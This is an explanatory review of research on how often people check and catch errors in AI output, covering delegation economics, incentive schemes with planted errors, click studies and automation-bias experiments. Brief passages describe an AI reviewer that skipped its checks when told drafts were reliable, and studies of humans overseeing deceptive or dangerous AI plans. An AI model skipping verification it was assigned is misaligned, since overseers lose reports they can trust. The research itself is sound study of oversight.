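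In this example the break-even effort is 1.4 points, so a worker for whom the task takes 1.39 points of effort does all of it by hand, and one for whom it takes 1.41 hands all of it to the AI. The gain from delegating is proportional to the amount delegated, so a worker who gains by delegating part of the task gains most by delegating all of it. Two employees with nearly the same ability can therefore behave in opposite ways, and a modest software update can lead someone who did careful manual work to start forwarding AI output unread.

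The switch between unchecked and checked delegation is more gradual in the basic model. The first moment of checking is only just worth the effort there, so the effort starts near zero and grows with the worker's skill. But a worker moving from manual work to checked delegation may go straight to a substantial check. Huang and colleagues also consider a version in which delegation becomes steadily less attractive as the worker delegates more. The jump then becomes a gradual change through a range of partial delegation.

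Two of their results contradict common advice. Giving staff a better AI can make their work worse, because people who check badly may be tempted to stop working by hand. Slightly improving someone's checking skills can have the same effect if they start delegating before they can check well enough to make up for the AI's mistakes. Larger improvements in checking skills raise quality. In the model, paying staff for checking that the employer can observe also raises quality.

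Huang and colleagues present the records of one clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases as an illustration of how the model connects to data. Working alone, the clinician matched expert labels on 17 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician matched them on 15 and took about a third less time per case. The AI alone matched them on 14. The model predicts this pattern for a weak checker, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

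### Why paying for accuracy breaks down

An employer could try to close the gap by paying for correct work. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found a problem with this, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the more reliable an AI becomes, the harder and more expensive it may be to motivate people to oversee it.

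Suppose checking an answer takes a worker $1 worth of effort and catches 80% of the AI's mistakes, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct answer. If the AI errs 10% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 98%, so the bonus has to be at least $12.50 to make checking worth the effort. At an error rate of 1%, checking adds only 0.8 percentage points, and the bonus has to be at least $125. At 0.1%, it has to be at least $1,250. The employer pays this bonus on almost every answer, since almost every answer is correct even without a check.

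*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that this problem is general. If pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct answers and workers are indifferent to risk, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/q. Other rules can also pay more for more correct answers, such as random spot checks, bonuses for overall accuracy and comparisons with other workers' answers. Under any such rule, the minimum payment for these workers still grows at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/q. That is much slower, so a well-designed rule might postpone the problem, but no rule based only on accuracy can avoid it as mistakes become rarer.

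The proof assumes that pay cannot fall below zero, so it does not cover fines, such as those that courts impose on lawyers. A fine costs the employer nothing when the work is correct, which removes most of the expense. But the fine must still grow as mistakes become rarer. In the example above, a worker would need to expect a fine of $125 per mistake at an error rate of 1% and $1,250 at 0.1%. For rare mistakes, a fine large enough to motivate checking may be too large to seem fair.

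Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. The employer shows a wrong AI output in a small share of tasks, for which it knows the right answers, and pays a bonus for each planted error that the worker corrects. The reward for checking then depends on how often the employer plants errors, not on how often the AI makes them. If the employer plants errors in 5% of tasks, the same worker needs a bonus of $25 for each one caught. The worker catches 80% of them, so the bonuses cost the employer an average of $1 per task, whether the AI errs once in ten tasks or once in a million.

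Planted errors work only if workers cannot recognise them without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest altering AI outputs or reusing real mistakes that people have already corrected. The reused mistakes look more natural, but an employer needs a stock of them. The paper's experiments, on survey and protein data, assume that annotators respond to incentives exactly as the theory predicts, so they show how much money the scheme would save if workers behaved that way.

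The remedy also depends on having an employer who can plant errors or pay bonuses, which someone at home asking a chatbot about a medicine doesn't have. If the provider inserted false statements into its answers to the public, it would create the harm that the check is supposed to prevent.

### The maze experiments

All of this assumes that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. The main experimental support is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023). Earlier studies had found that people accept wrong AI answers just as often when the answers come with explanations, and many researchers blamed habits of thought. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that the explanations had been too much work to check. They also point out that people rarely use a suggested auto-reply for an important email to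 their boss.

The researchers ran five studies with 731 people in the United States, recruited online. For each maze, participants had to pick the correct exit from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Easy mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and hard ones 50 by 50. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written as a list of directions such as "left, up, right". When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

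The researchers measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. The table gives their estimates of how each change affected it, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean more overreliance.

| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Medium maze instead of easy, suggestion only | +3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Adding a highlighted route, easy maze | −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) |
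| Adding a highlighted route, medium maze | −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) |
| Adding a highlighted route, hard maze | −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) |
| Written directions instead of a highlighted route, hard maze | +1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent, hard maze | −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41) |

Read as differences in log-odds, the estimates imply that the highlighted route reduced the odds of accepting a wrong answer in a hard maze by about 80%, and the larger bonus reduced them by about 60%. The route made no clear difference in easy mazes, which people could solve almost as quickly without it. Written directions were no better than no explanation. In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

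In the fifth study, researchers measured how much pay people would give up for easier checking. Participants chose repeatedly between working with the suggestion alone for 100 credits and working with an explanation for less, and the researchers adjusted the lower payment until people had no preference. People gave up about 19 credits more for a highlighted route than for written directions, and about 17 more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in easy ones. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents, but people valued explanations most when they saved the most work.

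The results on maze size have another possible explanation. A person who tries to solve a large maze and gets lost may fall back on the AI's suggestion, which counts as overreliance even though the person tried to check. The bonus study is less open to this explanation because the mazes were equally hard in both halves and only the reward changed. Multiplying the reward by 50 had a real but modest effect, reducing the odds of overreliance by a factor of about 2.5. People do respond to incentives, but far less precisely than Lijo's ideal user.

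In the first three studies, participants earned a flat $4 however many mazes they got right. Someone who cared only about money would have accepted every suggestion and finished early. Many people checked anyway, so they must have had other reasons, such as enjoying the puzzle or wanting to do the job properly. Models that count only private costs will predict too little checking, at least in a short and fairly pleasant task.

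Vasconcelos and colleagues also report two earlier attempts in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They stopped both studies before reaching the planned number of participants, after early results showed no large effect. They think the longer passages were still easy to skim, so the supposedly hard version took little extra effort. They may be right, but they chose the task that supported their theory after finding no large effect in one much closer to everyday AI use.

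### Users do not know the error rate

The argument's weak point is *q*, because the formulas assume the user knows how often the AI is wrong on this kind of task, and hardly anyone does. A user who skips checks because the AI seems reliable may be weighing the tradeoff correctly but with a wrong estimate of the error rate.

Lijo calculates what such a mistake costs. Suppose the AI errs 10% of the time and the user believes it errs 1% of the time. With the costs from the first example, and counting the whole ten hours, the user should check for 12.3 minutes but checks for less than one. Including the repairs that no longer happen, the user saves about 12 minutes per draft. But mistakes now escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%, which costs an expected 46 minutes later on. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. In general, underestimating the error rate by a factor of *m* costs

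k × (m − 1 − ln m)

minutes, as long as the user still checks a little. The opposite mistake is much cheaper. A user who thinks the AI errs ten times as often as it does wastes about seven minutes per draft.

The user notices seven wasted minutes the same day, whereas the 46-minute loss is an average over many drafts and may fall on someone else. A user who judges by how quickly the work gets done will therefore conclude that trusting the AI was right.

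People who skip checks lose information they need to judge whether skipping is sensible. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), Biswas simulates 400 users who learn how good an AI is by using it. They find out whether an answer is right only when they verify it, and otherwise get a weaker signal that errs on the optimistic side. When the simulated users could also see their peers accepting answers unchecked, and treated that as normal, Biswas's measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. The optimism of the weaker signal is an assumption of the model, so the simulation shows what would follow from it but not how strong it is in real users.

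Lijo's AI reviewer checked much less when it was told the drafts were more reliable than they were. When the drafts were wrong 30% of the time but Lijo told the reviewer 3%, it made about seven fewer of the nine possible lookups, and mistakes got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. An instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing. Human users may react differently.

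It is hard to tell from people's behavior whether they misjudge an AI or care little about its mistakes. Lijo discusses a well-known experiment in which management consultants given GPT-4 for a task it handled badly were faster than a control group and more often wrong. They may have overestimated the AI, or they may have judged it correctly and cared little about a mistake in an experiment. Lijo concludes that the published results can't show which explanation is right, and that an experimenter would have to vary the stakes or tell people the error rate. This matters for policy because information helps only people who have misjudged the AI. The user who bears 60 of the 600 minutes would skip the check at an error rate of 5% even if they knew the exact rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also treats workers' misperception of AI capability as a factor in how much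 effort they make, and therefore in whether a better AI improves the joint result.

A user could measure the error rate by checking a series of drafts thoroughly, but confirming a low rate takes many drafts. If the AI errs with probability *q*, the chance that *n* drafts in a row are all correct is (1 − q)^n. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, the user needs enough correct drafts that this chance would be below 5% at any higher rate. That takes 352 drafts, all checked and all free of mistakes. At 15 minutes each, the checking would take 88 hours, and under exponential detection it would still miss 5% of mistakes.

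Even a good AI will often fail this test. In Lijo's example, an AI that gets 0.5% of drafts wrong is safe to use unchecked, but it has only a 17% chance of producing 352 correct drafts in a row. The evidence also covers only one kind of task and one version of the AI.

The user with the 10% threshold needs far less evidence. About 29 clean drafts would show that skipping the check is in that user's own interest, and many people who use an assistant every day could collect that many in a few weeks. They would then have good grounds to stop checking, but they would know almost nothing about whether the error rate is low enough for the people who receive their work.

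## How often people check what AI tells them

AI companies and courts expect users to check AI output, but the economic models in the previous section predict that users often won't. How often users check is hard to measure because most checking leaves no record. Clicks on cited sources are recorded, so they make up most of the field evidence.

### Clicks in AI search

The best-known figures come from a Pew Research Center study, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the web browsing of 900 consenting US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. Participants clicked a source cited in the Overview on only about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of these visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview. They also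 stopped browsing altogether more often after seeing a page with an Overview (26% of visits) than after seeing one without (16%).

The study is observational, and Google may show Overviews mainly for questions that a short answer can settle. But the differences remained after the researchers controlled for query length and form and for differences between people.

The 1% figure is probably a little too low. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three cited links, which were all that Google highlighted on a desktop screen unless the reader asked for more. They also collected the result pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches. If Google had replaced a link by then, a click on the original link in March would have looked like a visit to an unrelated site.

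Google's AI Overviews have also changed since 2025. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) found that about 42% of the searches they recorded in January and February 2026 produced one. That spring, Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 13.7% of trending queries but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

Agarwal and Sen also ran an experiment to separate the effect of an Overview from the effect of the question. Just over 1,000 Americans installed a browser extension and kept it for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for one group. For another, it removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap, and hardly anyone noticed. On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 unpaid clicks to outside websites per search, and people who didn't made 0.61. With the Overview, 72% of searches led to no such click, compared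 with 54% without it.

This drop doesn't mean that people checked less, because in an ordinary search they open a page to get the answer. An Overview already gives them an answer, so opening a page becomes optional. In the experiment, most people didn't open one, and they were just as satisfied with Google either way.

Readers follow citations much more often on a newspaper's own website. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that The Washington Post ran on 37,561 readers in October and November 2024. Some readers saw only ordinary search results, while others also saw an AI answer above the results that cited up to five Post articles. The table shows what readers did right after each search.

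| Next action after a search | Ordinary results only | With an AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article that the AI answer cited | – | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the visit | 21.1% | 21.3% |

The 14.3% is far above Pew's 1%, but people who search a newspaper's archive usually want to read an article. The figure may also include articles that readers reached through the ordinary results, because Lee and colleagues counted any article that an AI answer had already cited during the same visit. Repeat searches doubled. Some may have been attempts to confirm the answer, but others were probably new questions.

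### Wikipedia readers rarely open references either

People rarely opened references even before AI search. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged readers' clicks on English Wikipedia for four weeks in spring 2019. Readers clicked a reference on 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices). Desktop readers can also hover over a footnote number to see the reference, and they did so on 1.4% of page views. Of the 24 million web addresses that Wikipedia cited, 93% received no clicks in those four weeks.

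By this measure, people open an AI Overview's sources about three times as often as a Wikipedia article's. The comparison is rough, because a Wikipedia article may be long and lists its references at the bottom, while an Overview puts its links beside a short text. Still, it suggests that people were already taking cited statements on trust before AI.

Piccardi and colleagues conclude that Wikipedia readers turn to references mostly when the article lacks the information they want. Readers clicked references on 0.68% of views of short articles but only 0.27% of views of long ones, and when an article grew substantially, its click rate fell. Readers also clicked references more often in low-quality articles than in better ones of similar length. That fits the same explanation, but it could also mean that a poor article makes readers suspicious.

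Low click rates matter less on Wikipedia than in a chatbot. At the average rate, an article with a million views gets about 2,900 that include a click on a reference, and any reader who finds a mistake can correct it for later readers. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader to catch its mistakes.

### What a click measures

People may click on a source for reasons other than checking. Lee and colleagues note that readers may want more detail or need to fill a gap in the answer. Someone who clicks through to a hotel's website, for example, probably wants to book a room.

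People can also check without clicking on a source. A reader who knows the subject may recognise a mistake at once. Others search again, compare two chatbots' answers or ask a colleague. In the Pew study, a person who doubted an Overview and opened an ordinary result instead would be counted in the 8%, not the 1%.

Even so, clicks can set a rough upper limit on how many errors people catch by opening other pages. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 28% of searches with an Overview led to at least one unpaid click to an outside website. If all these people were checking the Overview, and everyone who checked a wrong one found the mistake, 72% of errors would still get through. In Pew's data, 9% of visits led to a cited source or an ordinary result, so 91% of errors would get through on the same assumptions.

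Agarwal and Sen got the higher figure partly because they counted every click from the results page, whereas Chapekis and colleagues counted only the next page a person visited. Both calculations assume that people are equally likely to click whether the Overview is right or wrong. But they count too many clicks as checks, since many clicks have other purposes and opening one page seldom verifies a whole answer. If users catch most errors in AI search, they must do it mainly from what they already know or by searching further.

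### Hovers and clicks in experiments

In everyday searches, people may have no particular reason to judge the answer. Experiments can make judging it the task.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people recruited online each asked ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five per answer. For some of those who saw citations, the links came from other people's questions and were unrelated to the answer. Each citation appeared as a number, and hovering over it showed a web address.

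Participants hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one, or 9.8%. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 hovered over at least one, and they did so in about two of their ten answers on average. Ding and colleagues count a hover as a check, which is a very lenient standard. Readers may be able to tell from a web address that a source is irrelevant, but they can't tell whether it supports the answer.

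Citations also made people trust the answers more, even when the citations were random, although relevant ones raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. The effect of random citations seems to have disappeared when people looked at them. When participants had hovered over an answer's random citations, they rated it 7.55 on average, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, a difference that could easily be chance. Although citations make an answer easier to check, they may also make people feel less need to check it.

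People who looked at citations gave lower ratings overall. Ding and colleagues think people who already doubted an answer were more likely to look. Looking could also have caused the doubt, since an irrelevant web address is a good reason to lose trust.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates in Hong Kong to use nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. The students had to study each answer and evaluate its accuracy, but the instructions did not mention references. Hover and click rates for references stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovers and 12% for clicks. Students often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, and their satisfaction scores were mostly above 4 out of 5.

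Twelve students are too few to rank the systems. The low rates are still notable because the students' assignment was to judge accuracy, although they may have already known some answers, such as why leaves change colour in the autumn.

### Checking documents, code and references

Clicks reveal little about people who use AI to make something, such as a report or a program. The companies that run the chatbots have the best records of that work. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analyses 9,830 conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in January 2026, excluding very short exchanges. Claude itself classified the conversations, looking for 11 behaviours that Anthropic associates with skilled use, including checking facts.

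In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, code or an interactive tool. Users in these conversations were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts than users in the other conversations, 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. But they gave more instructions at the start and were 14.7 points more likely to clarify their goal.

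Anthropic suggests that users may see no need to check work that looks finished. It adds that some artifacts, such as a web page's design, may depend less on facts, and that users may check artifacts outside the conversation. Checks outside the conversation could explain the whole difference, since someone who asks for a program will naturally check it by running it, and this may not appear in Claude's logs.

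Researchers who use AI to write code describe running the code to check it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed accounts from a 2025 survey led from the University of Michigan, mostly of people at US universities. Each respondent described one recent task and answered "How did you determine if the output of the generative AI tool was acceptable?" Because the question presupposes a check, the survey cannot show how many people skipped it. The table gives the methods described in 506 usable accounts, some of which included more than one.

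| Method | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Looked at its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot or other image it produced | 16.2% |
| Relied on expertise or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the result with a known one | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked the AI to explain the code | 2.8% |
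| Asked another person to review it | 2.0% |

Running code is a real check that click data would miss, but it mainly catches faults that stop the program or produce an obviously strange result. A script that merges two datasets incorrectly may run without an error. In 26 of the 121 accounts of data handling, running the code was the only check the researcher mentioned. Automated tests and review by a second person, which professional software teams use to find less visible faults, were rare.

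More experienced programmers did not report more kinds of checks. The methods people used did not reliably predict how confident they were in their own evaluation. Their confidence was more closely related to their trust in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task alone, so it is weak evidence that they checked properly.

References should be easier to check than code, since searching for a title takes seconds. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers recruited through social media and email. (This team, from Nankai and Tsinghua universities in China, is not the one that measured AI Overviews.) Of the 75 who used AI tools, 13 (17.3%) said they cite papers an AI suggested without reading them. Among all 94, 41.5% said they copy and paste entries in BibTeX, a standard format for references, without checking them. Most respondents get their references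 from Google Scholar, so this copying is more a general habit than a response to AI. Of the 30 who review other people's papers, 23 do not check the references thoroughly.

Yet 86.7% also reported verifying citations, and the researchers suspect that people overstated how careful they are. Published papers are evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's memory. The same team examined 56,381 papers from AI and computer security conferences and found 604 with at least one invalid reference. The share of papers with invalid references rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

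Such errors existed before chatbots, so AI cannot have caused all of them. But the papers' authors and reviewers evidently did not look up the invalid references, or did not act on what they found. The count also misses most unchecked references, because readers cannot tell that a reference went unchecked if the paper it cites exists.

### Whether checking rises with the stakes

A low average check rate would be less worrying if people mainly checked the answers that could hurt them. The click studies can't show whether they do, because Chapekis and colleagues sorted searches by length and grammar, not by topic, and Agarwal and Sen left their analysis by type of query for a later version of the paper. People could be clicking almost never on film trivia and much more often on drug doses, and the average could still be 1%.

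In the maze experiments in the previous section, a larger bonus reduced overreliance, which is some evidence that stakes matter. But the bonuses were small, and mistakes had no lasting consequences for the participants.

Programmers described more than one kind of check in 34 of 59 accounts of mathematical or scientific computing and in 33 of 88 accounts of debugging. The difference may have little to do with stakes, since a programmer who is fixing a bug can see the error message disappear, while a wrong solution to an equation may look just like a right one. One researcher told O'Brien and colleagues that the longer and more complicated the work became, "the less I read it".

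One would expect this if the important tasks also take longer to check. In Lijo's model, if a contract matters ten times as much as an email and its mistakes take ten times as long to find, the checking threshold is the same for both. A user who sends the email unchecked because the AI's error rate seems below the threshold would then have the same reason to sign the contract unchecked.

People who know about a problem may still not check for it. In the *GHOSTCITE* survey, 76.6% of researchers called invented citations a major problem or a critical crisis, including at least some of those who paste references without checking them.

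To settle the question, researchers would need to know which answers were wrong, what was at stake, and what people did next. They could collect much of this with existing methods. Agarwal and Sen's extension records clicks, scrolling and time spent on pages, and Xu and colleagues compared the claims in thousands of Overviews with their sources. Using both methods on the same searches would show whether people open sources more often when an Overview is wrong, and whether they do so more for medical questions than for sports results.

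The study would have to be large. In the extension experiment, the participants who were shown Overviews together saw about 15,000 in two weeks. If 10% were wrong and 1% of all Overviews led to a click on a cited source, only about 15 of those clicks would have followed a wrong answer, too few to compare one topic with another. Google could collect far more such clicks from its own search logs.

Researchers could also vary the stakes at random, for example by paying participants different amounts for correct decisions based on AI answers. They would still need to ask a sample of users, soon after each answer, whether they doubted it and what they did about it, because a reader who spots a mistake from memory may never click on anything.

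## How often people catch the errors they are shown

A user who opens a source or rereads a draft must still recognise an error to stop it. Recognition is easier to study than checking, because an experimenter can plant an error and see how people respond. But most such experiments don't record whether participants looked for evidence. Someone who accepts a planted error may have examined it and misjudged it, or never examined it, so many of the results below mix the catch rate with the check rate.

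### Flight simulators

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999, and Skitka's report to NASA describes it in detail. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a set of gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The researchers told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

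Students with the aid missed 41% of the six unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong. Almost a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89% compared with 84% for those without it.

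On average, the students thought the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so overestimating its reliability doesn't explain these errors. Those who made more errors were more likely to say that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map.

In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no difference. Telling students that they must verify every instruction, or showing the word "Verify" beside each one, made no difference either, which suggests that the standing notices on chatbots may not help. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand obeyed an average of 2.6 out of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

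Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. The problem affected experts as well as novices, and practice did not remove it. They also concluded that training and instructions could not prevent automation bias. This fits Skitka's results if "prevent" means "eliminate", because Skitka found that one kind of training reduced one kind of error.

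### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have found it in radiology and airport baggage screening. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. When cancerous cells were more common, students missed a smaller share of them but raised more false alarms.

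Part of this effect is sensible. Suppose a certain kind of odd phrasing is 20 times as common in wrong AI answers as in right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, an answer with this phrasing has a 95% chance of being wrong. If 10% are wrong, the chance is 69%, and if 1% are wrong, it is 17%. A reader who rejects answers that are probably wrong will reject this one in the first two cases and accept it in the third, even though the evidence and the reader's skill are the same. A 17% chance of error may still justify a closer look when the stakes are high, but the reader has to treat the odd phrasing as a reason to investigate before deciding.

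A more accurate AI can therefore lower the catch rate even if users spend as long on each check as before. For example, if the error rate fell from 10% to 1% while the catch rate fell from 80% to 50%, a user who checked everything would miss errors in 0.5% of outputs instead of 2%. Missed errors would fall fourfold, less than the tenfold drop in errors made.

Asking more people does not necessarily help. Epping and colleagues combined the students' judgments by majority vote and found that, when 10% of the cells were cancerous, groups of seven missed more of them than individuals did. If three people each have an independent 49% chance of spotting a target, a majority of them will spot it 48.5% of the time. A rule that lets any one person raise the alarm would catch more targets but also produce more false alarms.

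In a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images, Epping and colleagues varied how common cancerous cells seemed. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels, but some contributors also saw practice images with feedback, half of which were cancerous. Those contributors missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. Planting errors in AI output, as Yin and colleagues suggest for paid reviewers, might have a similar effect, because the reviewers would see errors more often. But the people in these experiments judged images, not AI answers, so the size of the effect for AI users is unknown.

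People may also put less effort into checking a system that is usually right. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, examines an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which 181 recruiters judged 44 job applications. Some had an AI that was 85% accurate, some had one that was 75% accurate, and some had none. Those with an AI were given a description of it. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application. By Collins's reading of the results, they decided correctly 74.4% of the time, compared with 75.4% for recruiters with the weaker AI and 72.3% for those with none.

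Collins doubts that the difference in decision quality would replicate, because it was barely statistically significant, but he is more confident about the differences in time and effort. The descriptions of the tools differed in tone as well as in stated accuracy, since one was said to have performed "very well" and the other "well". He adds that the recruiters would have scored 85% if they had simply followed the better AI. They paid too little attention to improve on its advice but overruled it often enough to make the results worse.

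An AI can also direct attention to the wrong place. In Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023), *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, participants inspected images of chocolate moulds for faulty bars. A simulated AI told them whether it had found a fault, and in half of the experiment it also drew a box around the supposed fault. When the AI was right that a mould contained a fault but drew the box around an intact bar, the box tended to increase errors. Eye tracking showed that participants then spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often.

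Müller and colleagues describe the same problem in mammography, where computer marks on healthy tissue led readers to clear patients who had cancer elsewhere in the image. They also report that the cues that help most when right tend to do the most harm when wrong. A user who opens only the sources an AI cites could make a similar mistake, because those sources may support every sentence in the answer while a page the AI left out contradicts it.

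### Wrong answers in place of "I don't know"

People who don't know enough to judge an answer can still avoid error by saying they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people do this when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Online text rarely mentions these details, and the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always answered wrongly.

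In the first two experiments, participants without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%. The next three experiments also paid some participants for accuracy. These participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
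|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

When people were not paid for accuracy, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2% across these three experiments. Replacing "I don't know" with wrong answers would not have lowered that share, so the AI also led people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right.

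Experiment 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without payment, confidence averaged 29.6 among participants who had no AI and 75.9 among those who could use it, although the second group was right only a tenth of the time. Users who are this confident have little reason to check further.

Payment helped only partly, raising accuracy among participants with AI by about five to seven percentage points. In experiments 2 and 3, where people could choose whether to ask the AI, payment also made them ask less often. In experiment 3, they consulted it on about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Experiment 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically, much as Google does with AI Overviews, and the results were similar.

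Under this payment rule, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. In experiment 3, paid participants with AI answered 16% of the questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, losing an average of 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent per question. Declining every question would have cost nothing, so both groups answered too often.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain these results because the AI was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. Someone who has found AI reliable on other questions may reasonably trust it about a film, and the researchers found that leading models often answered most of the six questions correctly. The experiments show that people could not tell from a wrong answer that it was wrong, but not how people would behave with an AI that is usually right. The researchers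 also did not record how many participants looked for evidence elsewhere.

### How an average can hide lost corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that people with AI help can score as well as before while correcting far fewer of the AI's mistakes. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous, whether a model was being deceptive, and whether a factual claim was true. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's answer.

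Some participants worked alone. Others saw up to three answers from the model Claude Sonnet, in random order, each with a short justification but no indication of how confident the model was. People working alone answered 62.5% of the questions correctly, and people who saw Sonnet's answers got 61.7% right. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong on its own, people were right 36.7% of the time without its answers and 20.6% of the time with them.

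This doesn't show in the average because Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, and people did better with help on those. The table scales the results to 1,000 questions.

| Sonnet's own answer | Questions | People right without help | People right with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **625** | **617** |

With help, people gained 48 right answers on questions Sonnet had answered correctly and lost 56 on questions it had got wrong. If they have the final say on every question, that is a net loss of only eight. But if their job is to correct the AI, the gains don't help, because Sonnet was already right on those questions, and the number of useful corrections falls by 44%.

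Dividing the work between the AI and the person had a similar effect. Google's Gemini split each question into smaller parts, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy rose slightly, to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini answered 96% of the parts, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

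Shi and colleagues do not claim that the help caused these changes. They ran the conditions as separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They also classified questions by how each model answered on its own, but participants sometimes saw a different answer. On some factual questions, the model could search the web when it answered alone but not when it helped people.

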